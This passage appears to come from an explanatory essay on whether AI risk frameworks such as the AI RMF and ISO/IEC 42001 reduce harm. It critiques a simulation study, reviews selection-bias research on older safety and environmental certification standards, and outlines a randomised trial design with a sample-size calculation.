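Simons and Broniatowski say they aren't trying to predict how real people would behave, and they list the use of simulated staff as a limitation. A more important limitation for the question of harm is that every simulated employee had the AI RMF, so there was no group without it. Even if real lenders behaved exactly like GPT-5.5, the study couldn't show whether the framework had helped them. The study also had no borrowers, so "risk reduction" means that a language model found a proposed mechanism convincing.

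The scoring raises further doubts. The scorer had access to each employee's role and, despite instructions not to rely on expected patterns, may have given executives credit for power that their answers didn't demonstrate. The last two columns of the first table are identical, and Simons and Broniatowski accept that they aren't independent findings. Risk reduction never appeared without strong Governance Translatability, but this result is less informative than it sounds because the rubric treats risk reduction as a further step after governance value.

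The result on fit is less circular. If fit made no difference, there would be about a 0.3% chance of all five successful copilot responses falling among those 11. But this calculation, like the very small *p*-values in the paper, describes only how one language model's responses vary when it is asked again. Another thousand responses would make the figures more precise but would add no information about a second lender.

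Simons and Broniatowski consider the test conservative because the simulated staff knew unusually well who did what. That is fair with respect to knowledge, but each simulated middle manager writes only one answer. A real one can also phone the chief risk officer or try again next week, so the study could exaggerate the barrier as well as understate it.

The idea about authority is still worth testing in a real company, and it is consistent with the interview studies in which practitioners were responsible for AI without enough support. Researchers could track whether a middle manager's warning reaches someone who can suspend the system, and how long that takes. The electricity company avoided the problem by letting the duty manager switch off the chatbot without asking anyone.

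### Selection and effect in safety standards

Researchers have much better evidence on management-system standards older than ISO/IEC 42001, because they have been able to compare certified companies with uncertified ones over many years.

The main difficulty is separating any effect of the standard from selection, the tendency of better companies to seek certification. Suppose that factories about to adopt a safety standard have 8 injuries a year per 100 workers, and similar factories that never adopt it have 10. Three years later the figures are 6 and 9.5. The gap is now 3.5, but 2 of that existed beforehand. A "difference-in-differences" calculation subtracts the other factories' improvement (0.5) from the adopters' (2), giving an estimated effect of 1.5 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers.

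This works only if both groups would have changed at the same pace without the standard, so researchers often use propensity score matching first. They use characteristics such as size and industry to estimate how likely each factory was to adopt the standard, then compare factories with similar chances. They still can't adjust for factors missing from the records, such as a new manager who applies for the certificate and also replaces the dangerous machines.

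*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that formed the basis for ISO 45001. It combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data for individual American workplaces. Safer workplaces were more likely to certify. The paper also estimated that certification itself reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and reduced cases in which a worker had to change jobs or restrict their duties by 24%.

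A Danish study of the same standard had a conflicting result. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified safety system with 12,297 matched workplaces that didn't. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was 14% lower two years before certification and 15% lower three years after it, which is practically the same. The later figure alone could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the certificate, when the workplaces already had that advantage.

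The two results may conflict less than they appear to. Dyreborg and colleagues note that the Danish workplaces may have improved while preparing for certification. If they began preparing more than two years ahead, the study's starting point would already include part of the benefit. The countries and the measures of injury also differ. Former federal safety chief David Michaels noted in testimony to Congress that the government estimates its survey of employers catches only 40% to 70% of workplace injuries. Certification could also affect how many injuries a factory records, making it look more dangerous if it keeps better records, or safer if it records fewer injuries for fear of losing its certificate.

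A standard can also have effects outside its subject. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched nearly 1,000 Californian companies to study ISO 9001, which concerns the quality of products and services. Adopters were far more likely to stay in business, and those that survived grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not.

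### Selection in the other direction

Companies with problems may also seek certificates, and a simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies will then make a useful standard look useless. This possibility is central to the research on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard.

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied 3,709 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, 151 of which had ISO 14001 certification by the end of 2001. In 2000 and 2001, certified facilities were out of compliance with air-pollution rules 11.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the others, a difference of about four days a year.

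They then built a two-step statistical model. The first step estimated each facility's chance of joining from its pollution, number of employees, past violations and other information. Facilities that had been out of compliance for part of 1995 and 1996 were more likely to join than those that had always or never complied. The second step, which allowed for who had joined, estimated that certification reduced time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or about four weeks a year.

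The estimated effect is seven times the gap in the raw figures, so its size depends heavily on the model. If the estimate is right, the certified facilities would otherwise have been out of compliance about 19% of the time, which is possible. The model assumes, among other things, that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by changing how likely it is to join. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by arguing that the rules mostly concern equipment and procedures, and they report similar results without it. Simpler models also showed better compliance at certified facilities, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Potoski and Prakash caution that other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined may account for some of the effect.

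Studies disagree about whether certification to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, reduces pollution. Potoski and Prakash's *Covenants with weak swords* (2005) examined emissions from more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists four studies that found no relationship between the standard and environmental performance. It suggests that the effect may depend on how much a facility already pollutes, since a heavy polluter may want the certificate mainly to reduce public pressure.

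### What carries over to AI

Selection bias almost certainly affects comparisons of companies that do and don't follow AI frameworks, too. If an insurer found that companies following the AI RMF had 14% fewer AI incidents than others, the Danish study would be a good reason to ask how large the difference was two years earlier.

The American studies of OHSAS 18001 and ISO 14001 are evidence that a standard can change results without setting limits on them, so AI frameworks might have a real effect too. The studies are more encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001 than for the AI RMF, because a certificate brings regular visits from an outside auditor. Potoski and Prakash suspect that such audits are partly why ISO 14001 worked. They contrast it with Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry that did not appear to reduce its members' pollution, and with a government climate programme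 whose members cut their carbon dioxide emissions no more than other electric utilities did. The AI RMF has no auditor and no members, so it may have more in common with those two programmes.

The measures used to study workplace safety and pollution are hard to apply to AI. American law requires most employers to record serious injuries, and regulators decide whether a factory is complying with pollution rules. Most AI harms have no such record. Unlike an injured worker, a welder whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected may never find out. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) points out that the main AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports and use different definitions.

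It's also harder to identify who follows the framework. Researchers could get lists of companies certified to the older standards and their certification dates, but no such list exists for the AI RMF. A supplier can also replace a chatbot's model overnight, whereas a factory may use the same machines for ten years. A three-year study of a chatbot might therefore measure several different systems.

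Research is more promising in areas where companies must report data. American mortgage lenders already have to report their decisions on applications, along with applicants' race and sex. The AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents will eventually produce records too, though researchers would have to account for companies that report more incidents because they look harder for them.

### What a decisive study would look like

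Random assignment is the best way to remove selection bias. California's safety agency chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection at random. Researchers including Levine and Toffel used this to study how inspections affected firms' injuries, costs, sales and survival, according to a review by the US Department of Labor. The trade magazine ISHN (2012) reported that the inspected firms did better on injuries, with no sign of lost jobs. Because the agency picked the firms at random, their better record couldn't be due to safer firms volunteering.

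Researchers can't randomly force companies to follow a voluntary framework, but they could randomly offer them help. For example, they could take a group of utilities about to launch customer chatbots and give a randomly chosen half trained staff to help apply the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile. The other half would get the same number of staff, who would work on safety without the framework. If the second group got no help, the study couldn't separate the value of the framework from the value of extra staff.

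After the launch, every utility sends its chats about hazards, with names removed, to the same panel of safety engineers. The engineers count the unsafe answers without knowing which group a chat came from. The researchers also inspect each utility's records to see which subcategories it applied and what it changed because of them. The main analysis keeps every utility in its original group, even if it ignored the help. Regrouping utilities by whether they used the help would reintroduce selection bias, because the more careful companies would be the ones that used it.

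Such a study would have to be large. Suppose the usual rate is one unsafe answer per 1,000 hazard chats and the framework halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 + 0.0005)/0.0005² ≈ 47,000

hazard chats in each group. With 1,000 such chats a year at each utility, that means 47 utilities per group for a year. But this assumes that all utilities in a group have the same underlying rate. If their rates varied with a standard deviation of one per 1,000, the study would need about 110 in each group.

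The researchers would also be ethically obliged to warn a utility immediately if an engineer on the panel saw that its chatbot had told someone to move a power line. The utility would then correct its chatbot, whichever group it was in, so the study would tend to underestimate the framework's effect. Injuries would be too rare to count in a study of this size, so the researchers would have to use unsafe answers as an imperfect substitute.

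Researchers could make a cheaper comparison when the law changes. If Colorado had enforced its 2024 act, they could have compared employers there with similar ones in neighbouring states, before and after the act required employers to run a risk-management programme. They would still have needed a way to count the applicants the employers' tools wrongly rejected.
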